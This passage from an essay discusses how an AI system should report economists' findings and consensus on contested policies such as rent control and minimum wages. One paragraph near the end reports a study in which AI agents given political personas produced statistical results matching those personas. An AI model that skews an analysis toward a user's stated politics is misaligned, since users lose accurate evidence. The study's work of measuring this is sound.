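Stressing the expert consensus is an alternative to leaving dissent out. Northwestern University's *The dangers of balanced climate change reporting* describes experiments in which people gave less weight to climate change deniers after reading a statement that stressed the expert consensus. Koehler's readers had only a table of percentages, so a plain sentence may work better, though he did not compare the two. For the carbon tax, an assistant might write that nearly all the economists surveyed think it is the cheaper way to cut emissions, and then explain the few dissenters'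 objections.

### Telling people what economists think

Reporting a consensus accurately doesn't guarantee that anyone will accept it. Sapienza and Zingales (2013), in *Economic Experts versus Average Americans*, put 19 of the Chicago panel's questions, slightly simplified, to representative samples of about 1,000 American households. On average, the share who agreed with a statement differed by 35 percentage points between economists and the public. The gap tended to be widest where the economists agreed most with one another. On the carbon tax, 93% of economists and 23% of the public agreed with the claim. Politics explained little of this. Even among Democrats who trusted markets, the group whose political answers were closest to the economists', the average gap was 30 points.

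The researchers then repeated three questions with a new sample, starting each with the words "Nearly all economic experts agree that". Support for the carbon tax claim rose from 23% to 26%. The share who thought the North American Free Trade Agreement had been good for Americans rose from 46% to 51%. The share who thought stock prices were hard to predict fell from 55% to 42%, although the economists had unanimously agreed that they are.

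People seemed to understand the economics, since 70% already expected fuel-economy rules to raise the price of cars. Sapienza and Zingales asked those who preferred the rules whether they would switch to a tax on petrol if the government promised to cut their other taxes to compensate, and only 17% would. When asked why not, 51% said they did not trust the government to return the money. The economists' answer depended on the assumption that it would. An assistant that reports the consensus should therefore report this assumption too, because a user who doubts it may have a good reason to reject the policy.

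Economists also read the questions more literally than the public does. Ninety-two per cent of economists agreed that the American stimulus package of 2009 had lowered unemployment, but only 53% agreed that its benefits would exceed its costs. Among the public, the figures were 46% and 43%. Sapienza and Zingales warn that anyone who publicised only the first result could mislead people who took it as an answer to the second question. An assistant could mislead a user in the same way without saying anything false, so when a user asks whether the stimulus "worked", it should give both results.

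Explaining economists' reasons may persuade people more than saying how many economists agree. Participants in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment did move towards the economists' view after a model argued for it, though the two studies used different questions and measures, so the comparison is rough. The argument for reporting the evidence doesn't depend on changing anyone's mind, because a user who hears the finding and still disagrees will be better informed when she argues against it.

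### Evidence from a few places

Critics of this position worry that an assistant will sound surer than the research allows. Suppose four good studies of rent control in rich cities all find a fall in the number of rental homes. The assistant can be confident about those cities, but the studies don't cover Lagos, where many tenancies are informal and officials may struggle to enforce a rent limit. Suppose a user there asks about rent control, and the true chance that the finding carries over is 60%. If the assistant says 90%, its expected Brier score, a measure of forecast error, is 0.33. Saying 50% would give a lower error of 0.25, so a vague answer would have served her better.

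Journalists make this sort of mistake without noticing. Nieman Lab's *This report sees journalistic "bias" less as partisanship* (2023) describes how the journalist Michael Blastland and the economist Andrew Dilnot reviewed the BBC's reporting on tax, spending and debt. They looked at 11,000 items, about 1,000 of them closely, and interviewed more than 100 people. Some reporters treated "debt is bad" as a fact, though economists dispute it. Other coverage seemed to assume that more public spending is good, or that tax cuts are. Some errors favored the left and others the right, and the reviewers attributed them to groupthink and a weak grasp of economics. They especially criticized reports that a government "will have to" cut spending, since it could also raise taxes or borrow more.

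The way people count expert opinion can inflate confidence too. On one statement about school vouchers in Sapienza and Zingales's data, 51% of the economists agreed, 43% were uncertain or had no opinion, and about 6% disagreed. Economics Observatory's *How do the views of experts and the public differ* uses a measure that leaves out everyone without a definite view, which would put agreement about vouchers at 90%. An assistant that reported only that figure would suggest a consensus and hide how many economists had no definite view.

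The reply is that these are all failures of calibration, which an assistant can correct by naming the setting its evidence comes from and lowering its confidence as the user's case differs more from that setting. "Most studies of rich cities find a fall in supply, and I'd expect the same in Lagos but with much less confidence" is still an estimate. The reply is only partly satisfying, because it assumes that the assistant knows when it is extrapolating, and Blastland and Dilnot's reporters did not. An assistant that cannot say where its evidence comes from should not give a firm verdict.

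### From single findings to whole ideologies

A user who asks ten questions and receives seven answers that favour markets may conclude that capitalism has won 7–3, but that tally would depend on which questions she asked and would treat policy claims as system claims. Some findings also don't belong clearly to either side. The panel's verdict on the carbon tax supports both government action against pollution and the use of prices to reduce it, so an environmentalist and an admirer of markets could each count it as a win.

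An assistant can reduce the risk that users will count a finding for or against a whole ideology by saying what the finding doesn't settle. After reporting that rent control tends to reduce the supply of rental housing, it could add that the finding concerns one way of helping tenants and isn't evidence against public housing or housing benefit. It shouldn't add such a sentence to every answer, because that would be tiresome, and some users will count findings this way regardless. But withholding the findings wouldn't stop them, and would leave them with worse information.

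### Equal treatment and equal conclusions

A calibrated assistant will sometimes look partisan, because the evidence need not divide evenly between political parties. People also bring their politics to the question. Stray and colleagues built their test from questions that people had written themselves, ranging in attitude from strongly in favour to strongly against. A plain answer to a slanted question will often contradict the person who asked it. That person may then trust the assistant less, which is a real drawback, as defenders of restraint point out.

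There is some evidence that models can hold to a finding when the user resists it. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports that three open models, tested on climate change, vaccines and evolution, did not retreat into false balance when users expressed doubt. Few questions in economics are as settled as those, so an assistant also has to tell a user's good objection from mere displeasure.

Treating views equally means applying the same standards to each, even if the evidence then supports one side more often. Suppose the best reading of the evidence favours the market-oriented answer on 14 of 20 policy claims and the intervention-oriented answer on six. To report ten for each side, the assistant would have to misreport four findings, deliberately biasing its account towards intervention. If the counts were reversed, the four false reports would favour markets.

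However, neither a lopsided total nor an even one proves that an assistant treated both sides fairly. An assistant that reports 14 to six could have reached that total by being gullible about one side's studies. Fairness depends on how it handled each claim: whether it asked for the same quality of evidence, stated each side's best argument, and admitted doubt as readily about findings the left would welcome as about those the right would.

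## How far economists agree, and whether ideology shapes their findings

An assistant that reports what the evidence supports relies heavily on what economists have published and how far they agree. Pluralists object that economists from a single tradition produced most of that record. The economists who edit the leading journals and make appointments at the best-known universities mostly model people and firms as responding to incentives and test the models with statistics. Pluralists think this method also determines which questions economists ask, so an assistant that defers to the record has already picked a school. They want the assistant to attribute each reading of the evidence to the school that holds it and let the user judge.

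An article for the Progressive Economy Forum traces the problem partly to teaching. It argues that economics courses now train students in techniques and no longer cover the history of economic thought, so students have little chance to question what they learn. Marxian, post-Keynesian and Austrian economists would broadly agree, but they have different complaints about the empirical record.

### Three complaints about the record

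Marxian economists say that mainstream research takes private ownership for granted and studies adjustments within it. An economist might measure how a higher wage affects hiring without asking why some people own workplaces and others have to look for work in them. Marx thought this narrowness served the owners. In *Capital* he wrote that after 1830 "hired prize fighters" replaced disinterested economists. His successors more often attribute the narrowness to funding and career pressures. They also use national accounts to make their own estimates of the rate of profit and the division of output between profits and wages. Real wages can rise while workers' share of output falls, so a Marxian would want the assistant to report both.

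Post-Keynesian economists, such as Joan Robinson and Hyman Minsky, think the mainstream kept only the parts of Keynes that fitted its models. They hold that firms invest without any reliable way to put probabilities on the future, that banks create money when they lend, and that weak demand can lower output permanently. If they are right, a study that assumes the economy returns to full employment by itself has assumed part of its answer about government spending. They also cite a dispute from the 1950s and 1960s, in which Robinson argued that nobody can add machines and buildings into a single quantity of capital without already knowing the rate of profit, which that quantity is supposed to explain. Paul Samuelson conceded much of the logic in 1966, but most textbooks kept treating capital the same way.

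Austrian economists who follow Ludwig von Mises deny that history can test economic theory. Mises started from the fact that people act purposefully and deduced economic laws from it, as a geometer deduces theorems from axioms. He argued that a historical event has many causes acting together, that nobody can rerun it with one of them removed, and that human choices do not follow numerical constants like those in physics. Suppose hiring rises in the year after a city raises its minimum wage. Mises would have replied that hiring would have risen more without the increase, and he would not have accepted any statistic as evidence against this. Friedrich Hayek was less strict. In his 1974 Nobel lecture he allowed that economists can predict general patterns, but he warned that they tend to treat whatever they can measure as the important cause.

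If history cannot refute an economic theory, as strict Austrians hold, it cannot support one either, so the shortages in Soviet-type economies would be no evidence for Mises's own argument against planning. Deduction also gives at best the direction of an effect, and voters need to know whether the effect is large. Still, Mises identified a real difficulty, since anyone who studies a policy has to estimate what would have happened without it.

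The three schools also disagree with each other. Many Marxians attribute the 2008 crash to trouble with profits, post-Keynesians to fragile private debt, and Austrians to a central bank that kept interest rates too low. The user therefore learns almost nothing from "some economists dispute the mainstream view" unless the assistant also says which school disputes it and why.

### Polling the elite

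Agreement within the mainstream is easier to measure. Koehler used votes from a panel run by the University of Chicago's Clark Center for Global Markets, formerly the Initiative on Global Markets (IGM). According to Chicago Booth's *Clark Center Panels*, the centre now runs three panels of senior faculty at elite American and European universities. Organisers usually send panellists a draft statement so they can object to vague wording. Panellists then choose one of five answers, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", or give no opinion, and rate their confidence from one to ten. The centre publishes every answer under the economist's name.

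The Clark Center's *US Economic Experts Panel* explains that since September 2022 its polls have used only two words for the size of an effect. A "substantial" effect is large enough to matter for the behaviour in question, while "measurable" refers to the direction of an effect. An assistant that replaced "measurable" with "large" would misreport the panel.

Gordon and Dahl (2013) analysed the American panel's first 80 questions in *Views among Economists*. Only 6% of answers opposed the consensus, and on 32 questions none did. Their definition of consensus was generous, because it treated uncertainty as compatible with either side. For example, 54% of the panel disagreed that new Federal Reserve policies would add at least 1% to growth in 2012, and 41% were uncertain, which counted as consensus because nobody agreed. Under a stricter definition, 30% of answers differed from the most common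 one.

Agreement depended a good deal on how much research existed. Panellists were uncertain roughly a quarter of the time overall, but uncertainty was 25 percentage points lower on questions with a large academic literature than on questions with none. The most divisive statement, that fracking for natural gas would significantly increase American exports of manufactured goods, has no obvious party line.

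Gordon and Dahl also looked for political camps among the panellists. They picked questions on which one answer fitted a market-oriented "Chicago price theory" view, and checked whether some panellists consistently gave that answer while others consistently rejected it. The pattern of answers looked like chance. Computer searches for clusters of like-minded economists found none either.

Van Gunten, Martin and Teplitskiy (2016), in *Consensus, Polarization, and Alignment in the Economics Profession*, analysed a longer run of the same polls and reached a different conclusion. They used principal components analysis, which finds the single scale that best captures which answers go together. Panellists who favoured the 2009 stimulus also tended to favour a higher minimum wage and to doubt school vouchers. This scale explained only 10% to 12% of the variation, but none of 1,000 random reshufflings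 of the data produced one that explained as much. Economists with Republican or other right-leaning ties were further towards the market end of the scale. Those at Chicago, Stanford and Yale were also further towards that end than those at Harvard, MIT, Princeton and Berkeley.

These results are compatible. A search for clusters detects separate groups, but most of the panel sits in the middle of a continuous range, so these elite economists differ politically by degree without forming two camps. Van Gunten and his co-authors also point out that the organisers asked many "softball" questions, such as whether a gold standard would be a good idea, and included no Austrian or other heterodox economists. The panel's agreement is therefore weak evidence on whether the excluded schools are right.

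### Surveying the wider profession

Economists have surveyed members of the American Economic Association about once a decade since 1976. *Consensus among economists 2020* (Geide-Stevenson and La Parra Perez, 2021) analyses about 1,400 responses to the 46 propositions in the latest round. Respondents could agree, agree with a proviso or disagree. The table gives some of the results as rounded percentages.

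| Proposition | Agree | Agree with proviso | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration generally has a net positive economic effect for the US | 78 | 19 | 3 |
| Tariffs and import quotas usually reduce general welfare | 69 | 25 | 5 |
| Fiscal policy significantly stimulates an economy with spare capacity | 63 | 32 | 6 |
| US incomes should be more equal | 65 | 21 | 14 |
| US government spending should fall relative to GDP | 23 | 20 | 57 |
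| A minimum wage raises unemployment among the young and unskilled | 30 | 35 | 35 |
| Demand affects GDP in the short run but not in the long run | 33 | 32 | 35 |

The proposition in the last row was the only one of the 46 on which the researchers found no consensus by any of their measures. It is also close to what post-Keynesians dispute. Few of the 35% who disagreed can have meant that demand has no effect even in the short run, since almost everyone accepted that fiscal policy can stimulate a slack economy. An assistant that presented the lasting influence of demand as a fringe idea would be wrong about the mainstream as well.

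Economists' opinions on some questions have changed substantially. In 1990, 86% of respondents agreed, at least with a proviso, that a large federal deficit harms the economy, but by 2020–21 only 61% did. Over the same period, agreement that the minimum wage costs young and unskilled workers jobs fell from 82% to 65%. Among the 22 propositions included in all four surveys since 1990, the share that met the researchers' test for strong consensus rose from 9% in 1990 to 32% in the latest round. Geide-Stevenson and La Parra Perez suspect that new research changed people's minds, but they did not test this. Changes in the association's membership could have had a similar effect, and earlier surveys did not report members' politics.

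In the latest sample, 47% called themselves liberal or very liberal, 42% moderate and 11% conservative or very conservative. The published results do not split the answers by these groups, but Van Gunten's *Mapping Economists' Belief Spaces Using Survey Data* looked for a political pattern in the 2000 and 2011 surveys. A single scale from market-oriented to intervention-oriented explained 31% to 33% of the variation across 33 propositions. To check whether the scale was political, he compared it with a survey of delegates to the 2000 party conventions. The propositions that separated Republican from Democratic delegates were largely the ones that separated economists, with a correlation of about 0.8.

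In 2011, all of the 50 most market-oriented respondents chose plain "agree" when asked whether the minimum wage reduces employment, while 84% of the 50 most intervention-oriented disagreed. Economists also divided along this line on government spending, redistribution, capital gains tax and environmental regulation. They hardly did on trade and exchange rates, so the consensus against tariffs crosses political lines.

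These results are all American. Amarante, Bucheli and Lara (2023), in *Consensus, dissensus, and ideology*, found less consensus among economists in Uruguay than studies had found elsewhere, so "economists agree" may be an overstatement when only Americans were surveyed.

### Changing the name on a statement

Surveys cannot show whether politics shapes an economist's reading of the evidence or the evidence shapes her politics. Javdani and Chang (2023), in *Who said or what said*, tested the first possibility with an experiment in which 2,425 economists in 19 countries rated their agreement with statements by prominent economists. Without telling participants, the researchers randomly varied the name on each statement, so that some saw a mainstream source, some saw a less mainstream one with different politics, and some saw no name. Participants agreed less when the mainstream name was removed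 or replaced with a less mainstream one, although 82% had said that only the content of a statement should matter.

A labour economist judging a claim about exchange rates might reasonably give some weight to the author's expertise. If participants were using names this way, the name should have mattered less to them in their own fields, and they should have felt less sure of their ratings without it. Javdani and Chang found that removing or changing the name affected experts and non-experts similarly and left participants' stated confidence unchanged. The effect also differed substantially by political orientation, which fits ideological bias better than a neutral use of expertise.

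The experiment is good evidence that economists judge arguments partly by who makes them. But it measured reactions to short quotations, and an economist who rates a statement lower because a Marxist wrote it may still analyze data carefully.

### Politics in published estimates

Jelveh, Kogut and Naidu (2024), in *Political Language in Economics*, trained a program to predict economists' political behaviour from phrases in their papers. They used economists whose political behaviour was known from outside their academic work, checked that the program worked on economists it had not seen, and then used it to estimate the politics of the rest. Economists with different predicted politics tended to work in different fields, but their language differed even when they worked in the same field and estimated the same quantity.

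The estimates differed too, including those of the elasticity of taxable income, which measures how strongly the income people report responds to the share they keep after tax. If top earners respond strongly, a high tax rate greatly reduces the income available to tax. Moving from the most left-wing to the most right-wing authors' estimates lowered the implied optimal top tax rate from 84% to 58%. In the standard formula, the revenue-maximising top rate is 1/(1 + *ae*), where *e* is the elasticity and *a* describes how incomes are spread at the top, roughly 1.5 in the United States. With that value, a seemingly small increase in the elasticity, from 0.13 to 0.48, is enough to lower the rate from 84% to 58%.

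This correlation has more than one possible explanation. A conservative economist might choose methods that give high elasticities, or an economist who keeps finding high elasticities might become more conservative. The 26-point gap also compares the two ends of the range, so most pairs of economists would differ by less. An assistant should give the range of estimates on top tax rates and explain why they differ.

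Publication bias can distort a literature even if every researcher is honest. Journals have tended to prefer statistically significant results, and researchers often leave other results unpublished (the file drawer problem). Suppose a policy raises employment by 1%, and many small studies each measure the effect with a standard error of one percentage point. An estimate usually has to be about twice its standard error to be significant, so only studies that find a rise of 2% or more will qualify. If journals print only those, a reader who averages them will conclude that the policy works at least twice as well as it does. Researchers who combine many studies can partly correct for this by checking whether the small, imprecise ones report suspiciously large effects. An assistant should therefore prefer a corrected summary of many studies to a simple count of published findings.

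### The same data in 71 pairs of hands

Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) ran the most direct test of ideology in research, reported in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*. They gave 71 teams the same data and asked whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes. The teams estimated 1,253 statistical models, and their results ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. Before starting, the 158 researchers had said whether they wanted immigration laws to be tougher or more relaxed.

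Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, reexamined these answers. Among estimates from anti-immigration teams, 11.9% were negative and statistically significant, compared with 2.8% from pro-immigration teams. After adjusting for the teams' disciplines and experience, they calculated that moving from an anti-immigration to a pro-immigration team was like moving from the 16th to the 63rd percentile of all estimates. Five design choices, such as which countries to include and whether to count immigrants as a stock or a yearly flow, accounted for about two-thirds of the difference. Other participants, who reviewed the designs without knowing whose they were, rated those from teams with moderate views highest.

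Auspurg and Brüderl (2026) soon challenged this finding in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*. They reproduced the numbers but argued that the result depended on how the original analysis had coded disciplines. Some categories contained only one team, with no other team to compare it with, so four teams whose results contradicted the hypothesis effectively dropped out. With those teams restored, the effect was no longer statistically significant. A blog post on the dispute, *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, quotes their finding that 81 of 84 alternative models showed no detectable effect.

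Breznau and Borjas (2026) replied in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* that nothing in the critique required a correction. They added that the critics had re-examined more than ten studies and found every one fragile, which suggested that the critics were biased themselves. The critics may be biased, but that does not settle how to treat the four teams.

The critics have the better case on present evidence. Before adjustment, the average estimates were close, at 0.014 for pro-immigration teams and −0.019 for anti-immigration teams, and the large gap appears only after controlling for discipline. Only nine teams were anti-immigration. Most of the researchers were sociologists or political scientists, so the experiment would be weak evidence about economists even if the effect held up. A commenter on the blog post also pointed out that some libertarians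 favour immigration partly because they hope it will weaken support for the welfare state, so it is unclear which result a pro-immigration researcher would want.

Whichever side of this dispute is right, competent people with identical data reached widely different estimates. A single study on a contested subject therefore deserves less confidence than its margin of error implies.

AI systems that analyse data could have the same problem. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) describes giving AI agents a dataset and a persona, such as a scientist who wants immigration laws "significantly relaxed". When *Inference after coding agents* (2026) applied this approach to the many-teams question, 13 of 18 agents with anti-immigration personas found significant negative effects, and 9 of 19 with pro-immigration personas found significant positive ones. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna,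 however, no agent reported a significant result that matched its persona. That is encouraging for users who state their politics before asking for an analysis, but it doesn't show whether a model has a slant without a persona.

### The mainstream reply

Mainstream economists can accept much of this and still defend the record. They argue mainly that since the 1990s they have relied more on methods that leave less room for a researcher's preferences, and that the results have upset both sides. For example, when a programme has too few places and officials allocate them by lottery, economists can compare winners with losers, who differ on average only in whether they won.

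In 2008 Oregon used a lottery to offer Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Many supporters of public insurance had expected coverage to reduce emergency department visits by giving people a regular doctor. Visits rose instead, although the insured had less financial strain and less depression. Supporters of school choice were also disappointed when a lottery for private school vouchers in Louisiana showed that using one lowered pupils' test scores. Atila Abdulkadiroğlu and Parag Pathak, who worked on the Louisiana study, had earlier used lotteries to help show that Boston's charter schools, which are publicly funded but independently run, raised scores considerably. The researchers' politics cannot easily explain both results.

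Bruce Kogut, who co-wrote the study of political language, told Columbia Business School that economics is probably ahead of the other social sciences in improving research quality. Many economists now publish their data and register their plans before an experiment, which makes it harder to try several analyses and report the one whose result they prefer.

This reply works well for policy claims but much less well for system claims, because nobody can assign countries to capitalism or socialism by lottery. A Marxian can also argue that we learn nothing about who owns the economy from a lottery for school vouchers, and a strict Austrian will reject the method altogether. In the survey of American economists, 22% disagreed that experiments are among the most effective ways to identify causes and evaluate policies, so doubts about experiments extend beyond the minority schools.

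### How much to discount a consensus

Economists' politics matter much more on some questions than on others, so an assistant should not discount all their findings by the same amount. It has little reason to doubt the consensus on tariffs, which economists across the political spectrum share. It has more reason to be careful about the effects of government spending, where economists' answers vary with their politics and few economists are conservative.

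One rough check is to recalculate a poll as if the political groups were equal in size. Suppose 90% of liberal economists, 70% of moderates and 30% of conservatives accept a claim. Overall agreement would be 75% with the political make-up of the 2020–21 survey, but 63% with equal groups. One group may have read the evidence better, but a gap that large is a reason for the assistant to look at the underlying studies and to tell the user that economists divide politically on the question. If 95% of each group accepted the claim, overall agreement would be 95% under either weighting.

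How much weight economists' agreement deserves also depends on the kind of statement they agree on. Eighty-six percent of economists agree, some with provisos, that American incomes should be more equal, but this reflects their values and deserves no weight as evidence about the economy. An assistant should also give less weight to agreement where there is little research. A World Economic Forum essay (2014) observed that economists can reach a consensus for bad reasons as well as good ones.

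Dissent from a minority school is informative to the extent that the school would have stayed quiet if the facts had been different. Suppose a school objects to 95% of the interventions that fail and 90% of those that work. If an assistant started with even odds that a new intervention would fail, the school's objection should raise that estimate only to 51%. An objection from a school that objected to 60% of failures and 20% of successes would raise it to 75%. The same arithmetic applies to a mainstream economist who opposes every tax cut.

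An assistant should therefore take most notice when a school says something its politics would not predict, or makes a risky forecast that comes true. Austrian economists gained credibility this way with their argument about prices and planning, and lost some with their warnings of imminent inflation after 2008. Dissent can also be useful when it exposes an assumption. Post-Keynesians, for example, object to studies that assume the economy returns to full employment. The assistant can then give the mainstream estimate, name the assumption and say how the answer would change without it. The Marxist complaint that the table leaves out who controls the work is different, because wage data could not settle it.

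## What the evidence shows on four disputed policies

Rent control, minimum wages, import competition and tax cuts for the rich are common subjects of political argument, and economists have studied all four closely enough for an assistant to say something definite about each. Many of the best studies use difference-in-differences. Researchers measure how much an outcome changed where a policy changed, then subtract the change over the same period in a similar place or group where the policy stayed the same. The difference is the policy's effect if the outcome would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both groups, and most of the technical disputes are about that assumption.

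### Rent control

Critics of rent control predict that it will reduce the number and quality of rental homes. Supporters answer that tenants can't buy insurance against steep rent increases, and that a family with jobs, schools and friends nearby loses a lot by moving. Evidence from San Francisco gives some support to both sides.

In 1979 San Francisco began limiting rent increases in existing buildings, but it exempted owner-occupied buildings with four flats or fewer. In November 1994 voters narrowly removed the exemption for those built in 1979 or earlier. *The Effects of Rent Control Expansion on Tenants, Landlords, and Inequality* (Diamond, McQuade and Qian, 2018) compared tenants of these buildings with tenants of small buildings in the same postcode that were built in the 1980s and remained uncontrolled.

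Five to ten years after the vote, 18% of unprotected tenants still lived at the same address, and the share was 3.5 percentage points higher among protected tenants. Protected tenants were also 4.5 points more likely to live in San Francisco, so many of those who stayed at their address would otherwise have left the city. Older people and long-standing tenants benefited most. Owners converted flats into condominiums or rebuilt, and the number of renters in the newly controlled buildings fell by 15%. Where house prices rose fastest, older people who had moved in only recently were less likely to stay than their unprotected neighbours, probably because landlords evicted them or paid them to leave.

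The 15% is easy to misquote because it refers only to the buildings that the 1994 vote brought under control. Small buildings held about 44% of the city's rented homes, so the loss was at most about 7% of the total. Diamond, McQuade and Qian (2019) used a model of where people choose to live and estimated that this loss raised rents across the city by 5.1%. In their brief for the Cato Institute, they put the cost to tenants at $2.9 billion, with 42% of it falling on people who had not yet moved to San Francisco. Existing residents still gained overall. These last figures are less certain than the rest because nobody can observe what rents would have been without the vote.

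For evidence from other cities, an assistant can turn to *Rent Control* (Kholodilin, 2024), which summarises about 200 studies for the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank in London. Kholodilin had already published the full review in a peer-reviewed journal as *Rent Control Effects through the Lens of Empirical Research*. The table gives his counts for six outcomes.

| Outcome | Studies finding a fall | No effect | A rise |
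|---|---|---|---|
| Rents of controlled homes | 56 | 6 | 3 |
| Rents of uncontrolled homes | 1 | 2 | 14 |
| Supply of housing | 12 | 3 | 1 |
| Construction | 11 | 4 | 1 |
| Housing quality | 15 | 5 | 0 |
| How often people move | 25 | 1 | 0 |

The direction of the evidence is fairly clear, but the counts don't measure the size of any effect, and a wartime rent freeze counts the same as a mild cap. Publication bias may also have skewed the counts. Nine of the ten published studies of supply found a fall, compared with three of the six unpublished ones, though six studies are too few to prove much. The last row also needs care because Kholodilin lists reduced mobility among the harms, but in San Francisco much of it was people staying in a city they would otherwise have had to leave.

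Recent studies suggest that the effects of rent control depend heavily on the law's design. California's statewide law, in force since 2020, allows annual rent increases of 5% plus inflation, up to 10%, and exempts buildings less than 15 years old. *Third Generation Rent Control* (Gabriel and Sayantani, 2026) found no detectable effect on the conversion of rented homes in San Diego. The cap there is 8.8%, while San Francisco's stricter local cap is 1.6%, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *All Things in Moderation, Including Rent Control?* The article also notes that California doesn't track the rents of tenants who renew, so nobody knows whether the looser cap has helped them. St Paul, Minnesota, by contrast, capped increases at 3% for all buildings, including new ones, and exempted thousands of homes after construction had dropped by about 80%.

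In France, cities can cap the rent itself. Morin, Regnaud and colleagues (2025), in *PARIS2019*, compared 559,300 adverts from Paris and eight large cities without such a cap. They found no evidence of fewer listings. The Paris cap lowered rents by about 4% on average and by about 10% for the smallest flats, even though around 40% of adverts broke the rules. In an analysis updated in July 2026, the French research institute IPP found that rents in cities with a cap were 2% to 4% lower after two years, but that some areas also had fewer adverts.

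A fall in rental adverts can mean that landlords are leaving the market or that tenants are staying longer. *The supply side effects of rent controls* (2025) helps to separate these explanations for Ireland by comparing districts on either side of the boundaries of the controlled zones. After the government tightened the rules in 2021, the number of homes for sale rose and rental listings fell, which suggests that landlords were leaving.

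An assistant could summarize this by saying, "Rent control usually lowers rents for people in controlled homes and helps them stay, but strict versions usually reduce the number of rental homes over time. I'm fairly confident about that for rich cities. Looser caps may reduce supply much less, and it isn't clear how much they help tenants."

### The minimum wage

In the simplest model of a labour market, employers hire fewer people when each one costs more. In a rival model, monopsony, employers have some power to set pay. To fill another post, such an employer would have to offer a higher wage and raise everyone else's pay to match, so it leaves the post empty. A legal minimum wage removes this reason not to hire, since the employer must pay the higher rate anyway. Up to a point, a minimum wage could therefore leave employment unchanged or raise it.

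David Card and Alan Krueger gave economists reason to take the second model seriously. New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour in April 1992 and neighbouring Pennsylvania did not, so they surveyed 410 fast-food restaurants in the two states before and after the increase. Average staffing, with part-timers counted as half, rose by 0.6 workers per restaurant in New Jersey and fell by 2.2 in Pennsylvania, a relative gain of about 2.8 for New Jersey. Most of that gain comes from the fall in Pennsylvania, so the result depends heavily on whether New Jersey would have had a similar fall without the increase. David Neumark and William Wascher challenged the result with payroll records from restaurants. Card and Krueger then used administrative data and found no negative effect on employment, according to Dube's summary in *US Minimum Wages*.

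Arindrajit Dube has co-written much of the later research on that side of the argument. *The Effect of Minimum Wages on Low-Wage Jobs*, by Cengiz, Dube and colleagues, covers 138 minimum wage increases by American states between 1979 and 2016. The researchers counted the jobs that disappeared below each new minimum and the jobs that appeared at or slightly above it. If employers only raise pay, the two numbers match. If they also cut jobs, fewer appear than disappear. Over five years, the two numbers almost matched.

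### Why two reviews disagree

Two overviews of the minimum wage research seem to contradict each other. In *Myth or Measurement*, Neumark and Shirley (2021) collected 70 papers on the United States and asked the researchers which estimate best captured their conclusions. About 79% of the estimates were negative, and 54% were both negative and statistically significant at the 10% level. Neumark and Shirley concluded that the evidence points strongly to job losses among less-skilled workers.

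Dube and Zipperer (2024) concluded in *Own-Wage Elasticity* that minimum wages have a small effect on jobs. They measured the effect as the percentage change in a group's employment divided by the percentage change in its average wage. The median across 72 published studies was −0.13. If a minimum wage raises a group's average pay by 10%, that median implies 1.3% fewer jobs, and the group's total earnings still rise by about 8.7%. At −1, job losses would cancel the gain in earnings. Dube and Zipperer call values between zero and −0.4 small and values beyond −0.8 large, but accept that others might choose different cutoffs.

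Both reviews can be right on this point, because one mainly counts signs and the other measures size. If 79 of 100 estimates are slightly below zero, most are negative and the typical effect is small. Neumark and Shirley avoided averaging partly because the studies cover such different workers. Dube and Zipperer share this concern, so they divide the change in employment by the change in pay. In their example, restaurant employment in one state appears to respond five times as strongly to the minimum wage as shop employment in another, but only because the restaurants had more workers near the minimum and so had to raise average pay by more.

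The reviews also select different studies. Dube and Zipperer leave out any study that doesn't show a significant rise in pay, reasoning that a minimum wage that raised nobody's pay is unlikely to have reduced employment. This is sensible, but it excludes a 2016 study by Jonathan Meer and Jeremy West whose result implies very large job losses. Dube and Zipperer also include research from Britain, Canada and several European Union countries, which Neumark and Shirley do not.

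The reviews also disagree about whose jobs matter most. Neumark and Shirley put most weight on teenagers and people with little education, for whom negative estimates are most common. They consider studies of low-wage industries less informative, and only 32% of the estimates in those studies were negative and significant. Dube and Zipperer prefer studies of low-wage workers in general, for which the median estimate is 0.02, close to zero. If a café replaces a teenager with a more experienced adult, a study of teenagers counts a lost job, while a study of all low-wage workers shows no change. An assistant should say which group it is talking about.

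Neither team is neutral, since Neumark or Shirley had a hand in 11 of the 70 papers they reviewed, and Dube and Zipperer both worked on the study of 138 increases. The disagreement continued in *Modern Difference-in-Differences, Same Old Answer*, in which Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez (2026) reanalysed that study and found job losses. They objected in particular that Cengiz and his co-authors had looked only at jobs paying from $4 below the new minimum to $5 above it, which misses better-paid jobs that vanish when a firm closes. They also objected to dividing employment by the state's current population. If people leave a state because a higher minimum wage has put them out of work, employment and population fall together, and the ratio can hide the loss.

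The second objection holds only if people do leave for that reason. When a state loses residents because housing is expensive, dividing by population is the right correction. City Journal's *Minimum Wage Defenders Proven Wrong?* (2026), which comes from a conservative think tank and is sympathetic to the critique, raises this doubt and also asks whether employment was already falling before the increases. Its writer reads the new tables as showing an average loss of around 1% of employment. The drop in jobs paying less than the new minimum was only about 1.7% of employment, so the loss would equal more than half of the jobs directly affected. A loss that large is a reason to suspect that something else was also reducing employment in those states.

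There is less experience with very high minimum wages. In April 2024 California raised the minimum for large fast-food chains from $16 to $20 an hour, about 77% of the state's median wage. In the revised version of *Employment Effects of California's Fast Food Minimum Wage*, Clemens, Edwards and colleagues (2025) estimate that after two years employment was about 3.5% lower than it would have been without the increase. Dube (2026), in *Labor Market Effects of California's $20 Fast-Food Minimum Wage*, used overlapping data and found that pay rose by about 7% with little or no job loss. His two main estimates imply that employment fell by about 1.3% and 0.3%. If pay rose by 7% and employment fell by 3.5%, job losses would cancel about half the potential gain in earnings, a much worse result for workers than the median study suggests.

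Customers paid for some of the wage increase. *The Effects of California's $20 Fast Food Minimum Wage on Prices* (Clemens, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) found that the price of eating out rose by 3.3% to 3.6% in four Californian metropolitan areas, relative to 17 elsewhere.

An assistant could fairly tell a user, "Moderate minimum wages have usually raised the total earnings of low-paid workers, with job losses that are small compared with the gain in pay. Economists still dispute whether those losses are close to zero, particularly for teenagers. I'm much less sure about the effects of minimums as high as California's $20."

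### Import competition and tariffs

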